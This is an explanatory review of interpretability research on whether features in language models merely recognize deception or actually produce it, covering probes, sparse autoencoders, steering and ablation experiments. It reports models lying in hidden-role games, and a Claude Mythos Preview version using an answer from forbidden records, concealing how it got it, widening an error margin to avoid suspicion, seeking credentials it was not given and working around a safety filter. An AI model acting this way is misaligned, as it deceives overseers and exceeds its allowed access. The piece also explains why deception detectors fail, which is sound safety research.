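# Features that recognize deception and mechanisms that produce it in language models

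## What it means to recognize deception and what it means to produce it

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining the computations inside it. Researchers hope to use it to catch language models that deceive. A model may write a false report or hide what it can do, and someone who sees only the text may be unable to tell, so an internal sign of deception would be valuable. But deception can leave traces in a model's computations for two different reasons. The model often reads and writes about liars, because people do, and it occasionally misleads the person using it. It is easy to mistake signs that the model is processing the topic of deception for signs that it is deceiving someone.

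*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists as an open question whether researchers can reliably tell "features that merely recognize deceptive behavior" from "mechanisms that generate deceptive behavior" (appendix A.2.1, question 1b). This is part of a broader question about whether interpretability can be used for safety evaluations at all. The paper is a review by 29 researchers from companies, universities and non-profit groups, who may not all agree with everything in it. Sharkey and colleagues expect that reliable methods may be hard to develop, but they add that a method that flags both could still help to catch the mechanisms (section 3.2.1).

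### Deception and honest error

A language model deceives when its output misrepresents something the model has represented as true and misleads someone for some purpose. The purpose may come from the prompt, as when a user tells the model to answer falsely (instructed deception), or the model may deceive without being asked (spontaneous deception). Definitions in the literature differ mainly over intent. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, requires that the system intend both to mislead the recipient and to achieve an objective, whoever supplied the objective. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) does not require intent. Under its definition, output is deceptive if it conveys the opposite of a truth available to the model, from training or from the prompt, and if a reader who believed it and acted on it would help the model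 carry out its instructions.

Shkolnikov uses a machine that tosses two coins to explain why purpose matters. One coin determines whether the machine announces that it will trade on insider information, and the other determines whether it announces that it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time the result is "will trade, will not admit", which looks like a plan to deceive. But the machine doesn't select concealment for its effect on anyone, so a researcher who judges by outputs alone will wrongly count it as a deceiver.

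Deception can also take forms other than false statements. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) distinguishes fabrication from omission and "pragmatic distortion", such as a true claim framed misleadingly. An experiment that limits the model to answering "True" or "False" can test only for fabrication.

A model that repeats a wrong date it has learned is making an honest error rather than deceiving, because its output agrees with what it has represented. To separate honest errors from lies, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, asked a model a question neutrally, recorded the answer as its belief, and asked again under pressure. In one setting, the prompt threatened a chess-playing model with shutdown if it played too well. They treated an answer that contradicted the recorded belief as a candidate lie, then used GPT-5 to remove doubtful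 cases, which changed about a quarter of the labels. Anthropic similarly relies on evidence that the model answers truthfully once the pressure to lie is gone. Role-play is harder to classify this way. A model playing a drug company's spokesman may blame a recall on packaging when the prompt mentions contamination. Hopkins and colleagues concede that the model may hold different beliefs while it plays the part, in which case the contradiction is not a lie.

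### What researchers can read and change inside a model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Each layer adds its output to one running list per token, called the residual stream. The model turns the final state of that list into a score for every possible next token.

A feature is a direction in the space of activations that researchers take to stand for one concept. To find features they often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small additional network that rewrites the activations *h* as a sum:

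*h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Here each *d* is a fixed direction, each *f* is the strength of that feature at the given token, and *b* is a constant. Training penalizes both poor reconstruction and feature activity, so nearly all the strengths are zero at any one token. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at a token. Because nobody can inspect millions of features by hand, researchers have a language model read passages on which a feature fires and write a short description of the feature, called an auto-label.

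A linear probe starts with a concept the researcher already has in mind. The researcher collects activations from examples labeled, for example, "deceptive" or "honest", and fits weights so that the weighted sum of the activations separates the two groups. A probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection with the output, so Sharkey and colleagues would use probes only to generate hypotheses.

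Testing such a hypothesis requires intervening in the model's computation. Ablation removes a feature, often by subtracting its term *f·d* from the residual stream, and the model then continues from the changed state. Steering adds or subtracts a direction, or fixes a feature at a chosen value, to change the output.

### Why training on text produces recognizing features

A language model learns by predicting the next token of human writing. A good deal of that writing concerns deceit, including novels, court reports and arguments about whether a politician lied. If a model reading a detective novel had no internal signal that a suspect's alibi was false, it would predict the detective's next line badly. Training on text therefore favours features that track anyone's lies, even before the model is trained as an assistant that could mislead a user.

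Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, lists an example in the residual stream at layer 23 of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which was not trained as an assistant. GPT-4o-mini automatically labelled this feature "references to the concept of deception or lies". Such a label describes the texts on which the feature fires, and is not evidence that the feature ever leads the model to lie. Templeton and colleagues likewise warned, about the deception features in Claude 3 Sonnet, that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things.

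A feature that recognizes deception will normally fire on the model's own lies too, because the model processes each token it has written before it writes the next. This makes recognition hard to separate from production.

### A toy model with two features

Suppose feature *r* is 1 whenever the text is deceptive and 0 otherwise, and feature *p* is 1 when the model is about to lie and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that the model lies whenever the score for a false answer, 3*p* − 1, is positive. This score depends on *p* but not on *r*, so *p* is part of the mechanism that produces deception, while *r* only recognizes it.

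If a dataset contains 100 of the model's own lies and 100 honest answers, the features *r* and *p* are both 1 on the lies and both 0 on the honest answers. A probe of the form (1 − *a*)*r* + *ap* is therefore 1 on every lie and 0 on every honest answer, whatever the value of *a*. Its accuracy is always perfect, so accuracy cannot show whether the probe depends on *p*, on *r* or on a mixture.

We now add 100 lies that the model only reads, such as lies in a novel. For these, *r* is 1 and *p* is 0, so the probe's value is 1 − *a*, and the choice of *a* matters for the first time. The table shows the score for a false answer in each situation, with both features intact and with one ablated.

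| Situation | *r* | *p* | Score | Score without *r* | Score without *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own lie | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| A lie that the model reads | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| An honest answer | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Ablating *r* prevents none of the 100 lies, while ablating *p* lowers the score from 2 to −1 and prevents them all. When the model is steered on an honest answer, setting *r* to 1 leaves the score at −1, but setting *p* to 1 raises it to 2 and makes the model lie. The score is positive for any *p* above one third, so halving *p* would not prevent any of the lies.

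### The tests and how they can mislead

The same tests apply to a feature in a real model. Researchers can compare its activity on lies the model tells with its activity on lies the model reads, ablate it to see whether the lying stops, and turn it up to see whether lying begins. The comparison needs activations from before the false word, since a feature that activates only afterwards cannot have caused it. It also helps to check the scores the model assigns to possible next tokens. Many systems pick the next token partly at random, and Shkolnikov points out that this can produce a false word even when the scores favoured the truth.

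Comparing when a feature is active can make it look like a cause of deception when it isn't one. Suppose a feature *q* copies *p* but does not enter the score. Like *p*, it is active on the model's own lies and inactive on the lies in the novel, but ablating it changes nothing. Interventions on real models have had similar null results. *Among Us* (2025), a study of models playing a social deception game, reports two SAE features that detect deception well, but steering with them did not make the model lie less.

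The comparison can also lead us to dismiss a feature that matters, because one feature may both recognize deception and help produce it. Let *s* be 1 when the model reads or writes any deceit, let *m* be 1 when the model has something to gain by lying, and let the score be 3*sm* − 1. Feature *s* then fires on the novel, as *r* does, but ablating *s* stops every lie.

Ablation has the opposite weakness, because it can miss a component that does cause the behavior. When one part of a network is removed, other parts sometimes take over its work, which researchers call the Hydra effect. Sharkey and colleagues list distinguishing this compensation from true causal pathways as an open question. In the toy model, if a backup feature switched on whenever *p* was missing, the score would stay at 2 and *p* would seem to do nothing.

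The SAE may also lack the relevant feature. Sharkey and colleagues cite a case in which SAEs trained on general text had no good features for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-style text did. Even a successful ablation locates only a feature, not the mechanism. The mechanism is in the model's parameters, which in the toy model means the factor 3 and whatever computation sets *p* to 1, whereas SAEs decompose the activations that are the inputs and outputs of such computations.

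Steering a model too strongly can disrupt it. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) amplified single features while Google's Gemma-2 models continued phrases such as "She saw a". Amplifying a feature that fires on the word "primary" had no useful effect at moderate strength, and at high strength it made the model repeat "school". A feature for hair produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair at the right strength, but at high strength the model only repeated "hair". Strong steering puts the model into states that never occur in normal use, so falsehoods that appear there may reflect damage rather than a mechanism for lying. Large ablations carry the same risk. Researchers guard against it by checking that the output is still well formed, but a badly disturbed model could pass this check when the only valid answers are "True" and "False".

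### Driving the output word

Arad and colleagues generalized from these cases, distinguishing input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text the model receives, from output features, which mainly influence the words it generates. They measured a feature's effect on output by amplifying it on a neutral phrase, "In my experience,", and recording how far the words favoured by the feature's direction rose in the model's predictions. In a sample of 100 features per layer from two Gemma-2 models, features rarely scored high for both roles. Input features were typical of the first half of the network and output features of roughly the last third. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also indicates that choosing features only by how well their activity correlates with a behaviour is not the best way to steer it.

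An output feature may make a particular output word more likely without recognizing deception or producing it. In an experiment where the possible answers are "True" and "False", such a feature can change the model's answer even though it isn't what makes the model deceive.

Suppose a model instructed to lie judges 50 true and 50 false statements and gets all of them wrong. Ablating a feature that produces the deception would make all 100 answers correct. But if ablating a feature that merely favours the word "True" changes every answer to "False", the model will be right about the 50 false statements and still wrong about the 50 true ones. An experimenter who tested only false statements could wrongly conclude that this ablation had stopped the lying.

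Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with Gemma-2-9B-Instruct in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They told the model to answer factual statements incorrectly and ablated 16 SAE features that both aligned with a truth probe and had a strong estimated influence on the choice between "True" and "False". The ablation changed 90 of 800 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False". Accuracy fell from 40 to 33 percent, which implies that only about 16 of the 90 changed answers became correct, whereas removing a cause of deception should have raised accuracy. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the features carry evidence for "True", so removing them shifts answers towards "False". The features causally affect the answer, but Tiwari and colleagues do not claim that they implement deception as a general mechanism.

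Even a feature that makes answers wrong in both directions might produce falsehood rather than deception. Shkolnikov proposes a test in which a model plays a stock trader. A trader who has used insider information can protect the gains by denying it, but one who has not gains nothing from a false confession. A model that favours the false answer in both situations has a preference for falsehood. There is evidence that the advantage of misleading someone contributes to the choice only if this preference is stronger when the trader has something to hide.

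## Studies of features labelled as deception: when they fire and what they change

### Forcing a feature on

Templeton and colleagues tested some of the features they found in Claude 3 Sonnet by fixing them at values far above normal. One fires on text about secrecy and discretion, such as black operations and anonymous donations. When they fixed it at five times its observed maximum, Claude planned to lie to the user and keep a secret. It wrote this plan in a scratchpad, where it reasoned before answering.

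Another experiment used a false statement that Claude produces without steering. When a user asked it to forget a word, Claude replied that it had, although its architecture makes this impossible. A feature for internal conflict, which normally fires on text about people torn between options, was active just before the reply. When Templeton and colleagues fixed this feature at twice its maximum, Claude's reply included the word and explained that Claude could not forget it. Turning up a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer. Someone who had only observed the conflict feature's activity could have mistaken it for a cause of the false statement, but amplifying it made Claude's answer more truthful.

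Such experiments show that a feature can cause a behaviour if it is strong enough, but not that it does so in normal use. Suppose we change the score for a false answer in the toy model to 0.4*r* + 3*p* − 1, so that the recognizing feature *r* has a small influence. When the model reads a lie in a novel, *r* is 1, the score is −0.6 and the model answers honestly. If we steer *r* to 5, the score rises to 1 and the model lies. But when the model lies without steering, *r* and *p* are both 1 and the score is 2.4. Ablating *r* lowers the score only to 2, so the model still lies.

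Templeton and colleagues gave a similar warning about features for hatred. Turning these features up made Claude write racist text, but they noted that this did not mean Claude would do so in normal operation, and that they might be forcing it to do what it had been trained to resist. They also wrote that their work "does not show that any features are actually useful for safety". They thought the more interesting question was when the features activate.

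Activity in normal use is also a poor guide to a feature's effect. Templeton and colleagues had Claude complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They ablated each active feature separately and measured how much the score for "Sacramento" fell relative to "Albany". The features with the largest effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, his team. The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active and the California feature the 97th, and only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects. When the sentence concerned the team's biggest rival instead, the Lakers feature still mattered but the California feature had little effect. They call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and ablation gave less tidy results on other prompts. Still, a researcher who inspects only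 the most active features during a lie could easily miss the ones that produce it.

### Labelled features during lies in games

Games with hidden roles are convenient for studying lies because the researcher knows each player's role and can check what the player says about it. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) adapted the board game Secret Hitler. They gave each model a prewritten transcript in which it was secretly the Fascist Leader. The transcript ended in the sixth round, when the other players demand to know whether the model is a Liberal or a Fascist. The leader wins by being elected, so an honest answer would probably lose the game. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them. All 38 models lied at least once. Six models that played a version with Snails and Slugs in place of the political parties also lied.

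DeLeeuw and colleagues looked inside a model during these lies using GemmaScope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. They examined features with auto-labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "falsehoods in political speech". Most of these features did not fire during most of the lies, and only one, labelled as secrecy in interactions, fired reliably. (An appendix describes two of the inactive features as "consistently flagged", but this may mean only that a keyword search found them.) The labelled features also did not fire on selected passages in which GPT-4, acting as a stock trader, hid its insider trading from its managers. They therefore failed to recognize deception even when Gemma was only reading it.

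The auto-labels may be wrong. A feature labelled "falsehoods in political speech" might respond to news reports about politicians' lies but not to a lie told by a candidate. Or the labels may be right but the SAE may have no feature for this kind of lie, perhaps because the model spreads the computation over many features. DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest both possibilities. The model also may not represent a bluff in a game as deception, since players expect bluffing. The features also did not fire on the trader's lies, which counts somewhat against this last explanation, because a report to a manager is not a game.

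*Among Us* obtained better detection from a similar game. Five crewmates perform tasks on a spaceship while two impostors try to kill them without being caught, and the players meet to discuss who the impostors are and vote to eject a suspect. The prompt gives each model its role and the rules, but no examples of deceptive play. The study took the SAE features of Llama-3.3-70B that best separated answers given under instructions to pretend to be honest or dishonest, then tested how well they distinguished impostors from crewmates. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random deceptive case above a random honest one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The table gives results for some of these features.

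| Auto-label | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The assistant should promote and embody honesty | 0.967 |
| Acts of deception and dishonesty | 0.851 |
| Discussion of manipulation, fraud, or deceptive behavior | 0.675 |
| The assistant is being transparent about its limitations and uncertainties | 0.500 |
| Contexts involving deception, lying, or questioning truthfulness | 0.182 |

An AUROC of 0.182 means that the last feature usually ranked the two roles the wrong way round. *Among Us* suggests that it may respond when someone analyses deception rather than commits it, which would make sense in a game where crewmates spend their meetings working out who is lying. A researcher choosing features by their labels could not have predicted that this one would fail while "Acts of deception and dishonesty" would work. This may partly explain why DeLeeuw and colleagues, who searched by keyword, found so little.

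The study also trained linear probes on Microsoft's Phi-4. A probe trained on a separate set of contrasting examples reached an AUROC of 0.99 for deception in the game and 0.94 for lying, where GPT-4o-mini judged which actions counted as deception or lying. The probes did not work on prewritten false answers to factual questions when no prompt had asked for dishonesty. *Among Us* attributes this to the model not trying to be dishonest. When the model continued from the beginnings of such answers, it often returned to the truth, writing for example that crossing your eyes for too long will make them tired and sore. The probes therefore seem to detect more than falsehood, but they might be detecting the impostor role, since the prompt tells impostors that they are impostors. The study acknowledges that its detectors could work for uninteresting reasons like this, and the same doubt applies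 to the SAE features.

That study tested probes and SAE features on different models, so the probes' higher scores do not show that probes are better. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared detectors trained on the raw activations of one model, Gemma-2-27B, with detectors trained on its SAE features. The detectors trained on SAE features mostly did as well or slightly worse.

DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success at separating responses in a stock-trading scenario. They wrote 149 prompts offering a chance to trade on insider information, and compared responses that made the trade with refusals. Ignoring labels at first, they looked for the features whose average activity differed most between the two groups. These features had labels such as "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns". A response that places an order uses different words from one that declines, which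 could explain the difference without any feature for deception. The responses were also grouped by whether the model traded, and a model can trade illegally without lying about it.

### Turning labelled features down

If labelled features produced the lies in these games, turning them down should make the players more honest. DeLeeuw and colleagues adjusted over 100 features of Llama-3.3-70B, using a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire that sets a feature between −1 and +1. The model, playing the leader of the Slugs, kept claiming to be a Snail. It lied whether the feature labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" was set to −1 or +1. *Among Us* steered the same model with the features that best detected deception. Weak steering did not change how the impostors played, and strong steering made them write nonsense. In one example, the model announced "HONESTY IS THE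 BEST POLY" and failed to choose a legal move. The hair feature in Gemma 2 had a similar effect at high strength.

For comparison, DeLeeuw and colleagues turned down a feature for bananas, and the model stopped mentioning them. This shows that the tool can change what the model writes, but the feature may simply favour words about bananas. If a deception feature similarly favours words about deception, turning it off need not affect the lie "I am a Snail", which contains no such words.

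DeLeeuw and colleagues report three exceptions in an appendix. Suppressing three features together as far as possible occasionally prevented the lie, but made the model's writing much less coherent. This might mean that several features produce the lie together, or only that the steering damaged the model. Turning up a feature labelled "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" led to guilty confessions in the style of public apologies. Turning up "People falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie in response to prompts that otherwise got honest answers. That label describes the victims of deception, which suggests that the feature recognizes lies rather than produces them. As with the secrecy feature in Claude, its effect at the maximum setting doesn't show what it does at normal strength.

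Steering the labelled features did not stop the lying, but this is weak evidence that they play no part in it. DeLeeuw and colleagues ran between 2 and 30 trials per model and lost some of their records. They give example responses from steering but no rates of lying, so they might have missed a feature that made lies somewhat less frequent. The prompt also told the model to play "ruthlessly to win", and they acknowledge that this prevents them from drawing conclusions about spontaneous deception.

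### Features chosen because steering them works

Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, had much more success at changing a model's answers. They used transcoders to study Qwen3-4B, a small open model. An SAE describes the activations at one point in a model, whereas a transcoder imitates a step of the computation. It predicts the output of one part of a layer from that part's input, using a few features out of many thousands. Researchers can then estimate how features in one layer influence features in later layers and, eventually, the answer, and draw these influences as an attribution graph. A transcoder is only an approximation, but it comes closer than an SAE to describing a mechanism.

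The 100 prompts gave the model a secret, such as the string "xhf2l1jk", and an instruction to keep it hidden. A user then asked for the secret. Lim and colleagues started from words such as "hidden" and "confidential" in the prompt and followed the attribution graph towards the answer, noting features connected with secrecy, concealment or negation. They kept a feature if steering it turned a concealing answer into a revealing one, or the reverse. This left 112 features, and they steered the ten that occurred in the most prompts together.

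| Steering of the ten features | Concealing answers that became revealing | Revealing answers that became concealing |
|---|---|---|
| Down | 100% | 0% |
| Up | 50% | 21% |

Turning the features down always made the model reveal the secret, but turning them up also did so in half the cases where the model had concealed it. That should not happen if the features simply produce concealment. The strength of the steering may be responsible. Lim and colleagues tested only one strength, adding or subtracting five times a feature's original activity *x*, which changes it to 6*x* or −4*x*. Ablation would have set it to 0. Since the secret was in the prompt and the user had asked for it, a model disrupted by such large changes might simply repeat it.

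The controls do not settle this, because Lim and colleagues compared the ten features with random groups of ten others from the same list. They had chosen every feature on that list for its connection with secrecy and its ability to change answers. The comparison can show that some of these features have more influence than others, but not that secrecy features have more influence than unrelated ones. It also favours the ten most frequent features, because the size of the push depends on a feature's activity. If a control feature is inactive on a prompt, *x* is 0 and steering does nothing.

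Lim and colleagues then singled out two of the top ten features, "Obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality", which fed into more of the other top features than the remaining eight did. Turning down just these two again made every concealing answer revealing, while turning down pairs drawn from the other eight did this to 45.8 percent of concealing answers on average. Turning the two features up made 17.3 percent of revealing answers concealing, compared with 3.7 percent for the other pairs. This is better evidence that particular features matter for keeping the secret, although some of the doubts about strength and frequency remain.

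It is less clear that any of this concerns deception. Lim and colleagues counted an answer as deceptive whenever it failed to reveal the secret, so a model that openly said "I can't tell you" would count as deceptive even though it misled nobody. Most of the labels refer to secrets, hiding or privacy, and only two of the 112 entries contain the word "deception". Plausibly, the features encode the instruction to keep the word hidden, so turning them down makes the model stop following it. The study shows that features can control whether a model obeys a request for secrecy, a narrower result than its title suggests.

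Even features that controlled instructed deception might not control spontaneous deception. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared directions for the two in Llama-3.1-70B. Their cosine similarity was 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no alignment. The two kinds of deception therefore seem to share only part of their representation.

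### Deception features in developers' audits

Developers have started to use features to examine their own models. Anthropic tried using SAE features and attribution graphs in its alignment assessment (a check for unwanted behaviour) of Claude Opus 4.6. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, describes what such features did during spontaneous misconduct.

In one case, Anthropic had told an earlier version of Mythos Preview not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing another problem, the model ran a search that was too broad and saw the answer. No concerning features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests that it found the answer by accident. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information activated strongly. The model submitted the answer without disclosing how it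 had found it, and widened the stated margin of error to make the result look less suspicious. At that point, features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation fired.

This is closer than a lie in a game to the deception that worries safety researchers, and the features' activity changed in a way that fits the sequence of events. However, the model had written in its reasoning that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight". The features might have been responding to that text, just as they would if someone else had written it. In another case, secrecy features fired although the text did not mention concealment. A safety filter had blocked a dangerous setting in a script, and the model planned to have the user add it later. Anthropic also used a tool that translates activations into words, and its output suggested that the model regarded this workaround as legitimate.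 Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the evasion of a check, and that their firing did not show that the model thought the evasion was wrong.

Anthropic also steered features associated with overeager, deceptive or rule-breaking actions, and found that strong amplification often prevented the action. The main example is a feature for "unsafe and risky code" in a session where the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials it had not been given. When Anthropic turned the feature down, the model pursued its task by ordinary means. Turning it up made the model search less often because it more often refused, saying that the task was unsafe. The output was still coherent at these strengths, so damage to the model does not explain the result. In some other settings, moderate amplification made misconduct more common, but higher strengths mostly produced refusals. Anthropic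 proposes that the feature represents both the action and its wrongness, so weak amplification makes the action more salient while strong amplification triggers refusal.

An experiment at a single steering strength can therefore give the wrong idea of what a feature does. The result may also depend on the version of the model, because Anthropic found that the effects of individual features often changed during the later stages of training. It had difficulty finding a clear relation between a feature's effect under steering and the change in its activity over that training. A feature tested in one version would need to be tested again in the next.

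## Experiments that compare what can be read with what drives behaviour

The studies of labelled features started from a feature's description and looked for an effect on behaviour. Researchers can also start from a probe that accurately detects truth or deception, then intervene to test whether the model uses the information the probe detects.

### A True/False test with an instruction to lie

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave models statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" and asked them to answer "True" or "False". The prompt described the model as honest, as dishonest or as neither, and the dishonest version told it to assess the statement incorrectly. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct judged 98 percent of simple affirmative statements correctly under the neutral prompt and 16 percent under the dishonest one. It still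 judged 44 percent of negated statements correctly under the dishonest prompt, so it did not lie reliably.

Long and colleagues trained linear probes at the last token before the answer. The probes could predict the answer that each of the three prompts called for, and did best around layer 21 of Gemma. Some SAE features also changed sharply with the prompt. In layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, one feature was active almost only under the honest prompt, while in layer 32 the most responsive features were active mainly under the dishonest one. They suggest that the earlier features suppress the truth and the later ones amplify the lie, but they ran no causal interventions. The prompts differ in words such as "dishonest" and "incorrectly", so features that only register the instruction would change in the same way.

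The probe results are ambiguous too. The requested answer always matches the truth under the honest prompt and contradicts it under the dishonest one, so a probe that reads only whether a statement is true could predict the answer in both cases. Jayabahu (2026) shows in *The Truth Was Never Gone* that such an overlap can mislead. Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for revealing a secret number, 0 or 1, to an ally and giving the other number to a rival. A probe trained to read the secret number from conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, as though the model represented the reverse of the truth. But with allies the secret number and the rewarded answer are the same, so the probe may have learned to read the answer instead. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation recovered the secret number perfectly from the same activations. Jayabahu does not test whether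 the model uses either piece of information, which would require an intervention.

### Two rankings of the same features

Tiwari and colleagues intervened on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct under the dishonest prompt. They began with a direction *w* in layer 20 that separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. They wanted to know which of the SAE's 16,384 features contribute to this separation and which affect the model's answer.

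The probe reads the product *w*·*h*. Since the SAE rewrites *h* as a sum of features, the reading is approximately a sum as well:

*w*·*h* ≈ *w*·*b* + *f*₁(*w*·*d*₁) + *f*₂(*w*·*d*₂) + …

One ranking orders the features by |*w*·*dᵢ*|, which measures how closely a feature's direction aligns with the probe. The ranking doesn't include the strength *fᵢ*, so a feature can rank near the top even if it is rarely active.

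The other ranking concerns the answer. Let *M* = logit(True) − logit(False), where a logit is the model's score for a possible next token. The model favours "True" when *M* is positive. For each feature, Tiwari and colleagues computed

*Aᵢ* = average of |∂*M*/∂*fᵢ*|,

which estimates how much *M* moves when the feature's strength changes slightly.

The rankings shared only 2 of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200. This is well above the 0.02 and 2.4 expected by chance, but most of the features that align with the probe are not the ones the answer is most sensitive to. Tiwari and colleagues then ablated features that ranked high on both lists (shared), an equal number that ranked high only for alignment (probe-only), and random features. They repeated the test on statements they had not used to rank the features.

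| Ablated features | Answers changed, main test | Answers changed, held-out statements |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 13% to 27% | 12.2% |
| Probe-only | 6% | 8.5% |
| Random | 1% | 1.0% |

In the main test, ablating 16 shared features changed 13 percent of answers and ablating 54 changed 27 percent. On the held-out statements, the gap between shared and probe-only features shrank to less than four percentage points. The comparison also favours the shared features, because Tiwari and colleagues chose them partly for their estimated influence on *M*, which determines the answer. On its own, however, that estimate was a poor predictor of what ablation would do. Ablating the 16 features with the largest gradients changed only 5.4 percent of answers, about as few as ablating the 16 most aligned with the probe (6.1 percent). A gradient describes the effect of a slight change in a feature's activity,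 whereas ablation removes all of that activity, which may have been close to zero anyway.

When Tiwari and colleagues removed the whole direction *w* from the residual stream, 18.1 percent of answers changed, so the results don't show that the model ignores what the probe reads. Alignment alone was a poor guide to behaviour, but they also selected 16 features using both alignment and activity. Ablating these features changed 17.6 percent of answers and moved the probe's reading more than ablating any other set of that size.

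The 16 shared features are the ones whose ablation, described earlier, lowered accuracy and changed 86 of 800 answers from "True" to "False" but only 4 from "False" to "True". Part of this imbalance arose because the model had answered "True" 710 times before the ablation, so there were few "False" answers to change. The ablation changed 12 percent of the "True" answers and 4 percent of the "False" ones, which is still an imbalance but a much smaller one than 86 to 4.

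The 710 "True" answers also make it unclear how much of the original behaviour was deception. The model got about 480 statements wrong. At most 90 of these errors can have been "False" answers, so in more than 80 percent of them the model called a false statement true. A model that simply favoured "True" under this prompt would make the same errors without working out a lie for each statement.

Ablation can also fail because the SAE has lost the relevant information. Tiwari and colleagues tried their method on a probe for cheating in code written by Qwen3-8B, and found that the SAE's reconstruction preserved only 26 percent of the probe's signal. Ablating SAE features barely changed the probe's reading of the original activations. They therefore recommend checking that the SAE preserves a probe's signal before drawing causal conclusions.

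### Steering from a position where a probe fails

Luikham studied longer answers, where a preference for one word cannot explain the results. Luikham gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct a fact and a question about it, and either told the model to deceive or described a situation in which it could gain by deceiving. When the model had not been told to deceive, GPT-4.1 Mini judged which responses were deceptive.

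A probe for spontaneous deception had a balanced accuracy of 0.934 on the tokens of the response, but 0.530 at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. (Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on deceptive and honest cases, so guessing would give 0.5.) The probe may therefore work on the response because it recognizes a lie the model has already begun to write.

To steer the model, Luikham took the average difference between activations in deceptive and honest cases and subtracted this direction in layers 19 to 32 while the model wrote its answer. The most effective directions came from the last prompt token, where the probe had failed. Subtracting the direction derived from instructed deception made 96.6 percent of spontaneous fabrications honest, and subtracting the one derived from spontaneous deception made 86.2 percent honest. Adding the directions on the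 spontaneous prompts raised the judge's average fabrication score from 6 out of 100 to 85 with the instructed direction and to 46 with the spontaneous one.

A small change to the toy model shows how steering can work where a probe fails. Let the score for a false answer be 3*p* + 2*t* − 1, and let *t* be 0 in every normal situation. A probe can learn nothing from *t*, because it never varies. But if we steer *t* to −2 while the model is about to lie, the score drops from 2 to −2 and the model answers honestly, even though *t* had no part in producing the lie. The instructed direction might work the same way. It comes from comparing prompts that ask for deception with prompts that ask for honesty, so subtracting it may have much the same effect as adding an instruction to be honest.

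Luikham also steered with six random directions, which on average turned 35 percent of the fabrications into honest answers. Steering in an arbitrary direction may disrupt whatever produces the lie. Selection could also contribute, because the test included only scenarios in which the model had fabricated once. Models choose words partly at random, so some of those answers might have been honest on a second attempt without steering. Either way, steering a model on scenarios where it lied and counting the honest answers could give a success rate of about a third for a direction unrelated to deception. This affects some results with labelled features. Lim and colleagues did not steer with unrelated features for comparison, and DeLeeuw and colleagues' occasional success when suppressing three features together could be an effect of this kind.

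Luikham's directions did far better than the random ones, but the test was small. The percentages are consistent with 28 and 25 successes in 29 scenarios, so the difference between the two directions may be only three answers. An answer counted as honest if the judge scored it below 50 for fabrication, so an evasive answer might also have counted.

### Attempts to make lying models tell the truth

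In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) found the reverse. Lies were easy to detect, but steering could not correct them. Nyoma asked small models factual questions, either plainly or in a role-play that required a false answer. Probes trained on one family of models separated lies from honest answers in two other families with an average AUROC of 0.93. Models from different families have different activation spaces, so the probes used each activation's similarity to the activations for 48 neutral prompts. For steering, Nyoma used a different representation, the average difference between lying and honest activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, so the 0.93 does not measure how well the steering direction detects lies.

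Subtracting this direction while the model was lying restored the truth in none of eight cases. Adding it to honest answers never produced a plausible false answer. The correct word disappeared in all eight cases, which initially looked like lying, but Nyoma inspected the answers and found incoherent, story-like text, with "Harmony" in place of Mercury and "Snowfall" in place of Everest. Adding less of it only made the model express uncertainty.

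Nyoma concludes that deception in these models is "linearly readable but not linearly writable". The role-play suggests another explanation. The lying prompts proposed a game of fiction and the honest ones were short questions, so the average difference between them probably includes the difference between fiction and plain questions. Adding that difference to the model would produce fiction. A direction taken from a bluffing game did no better, which counts against this explanation, but eight cases are too few to settle much, since a method that worked a quarter of the time would fail on all eight about one time in ten.

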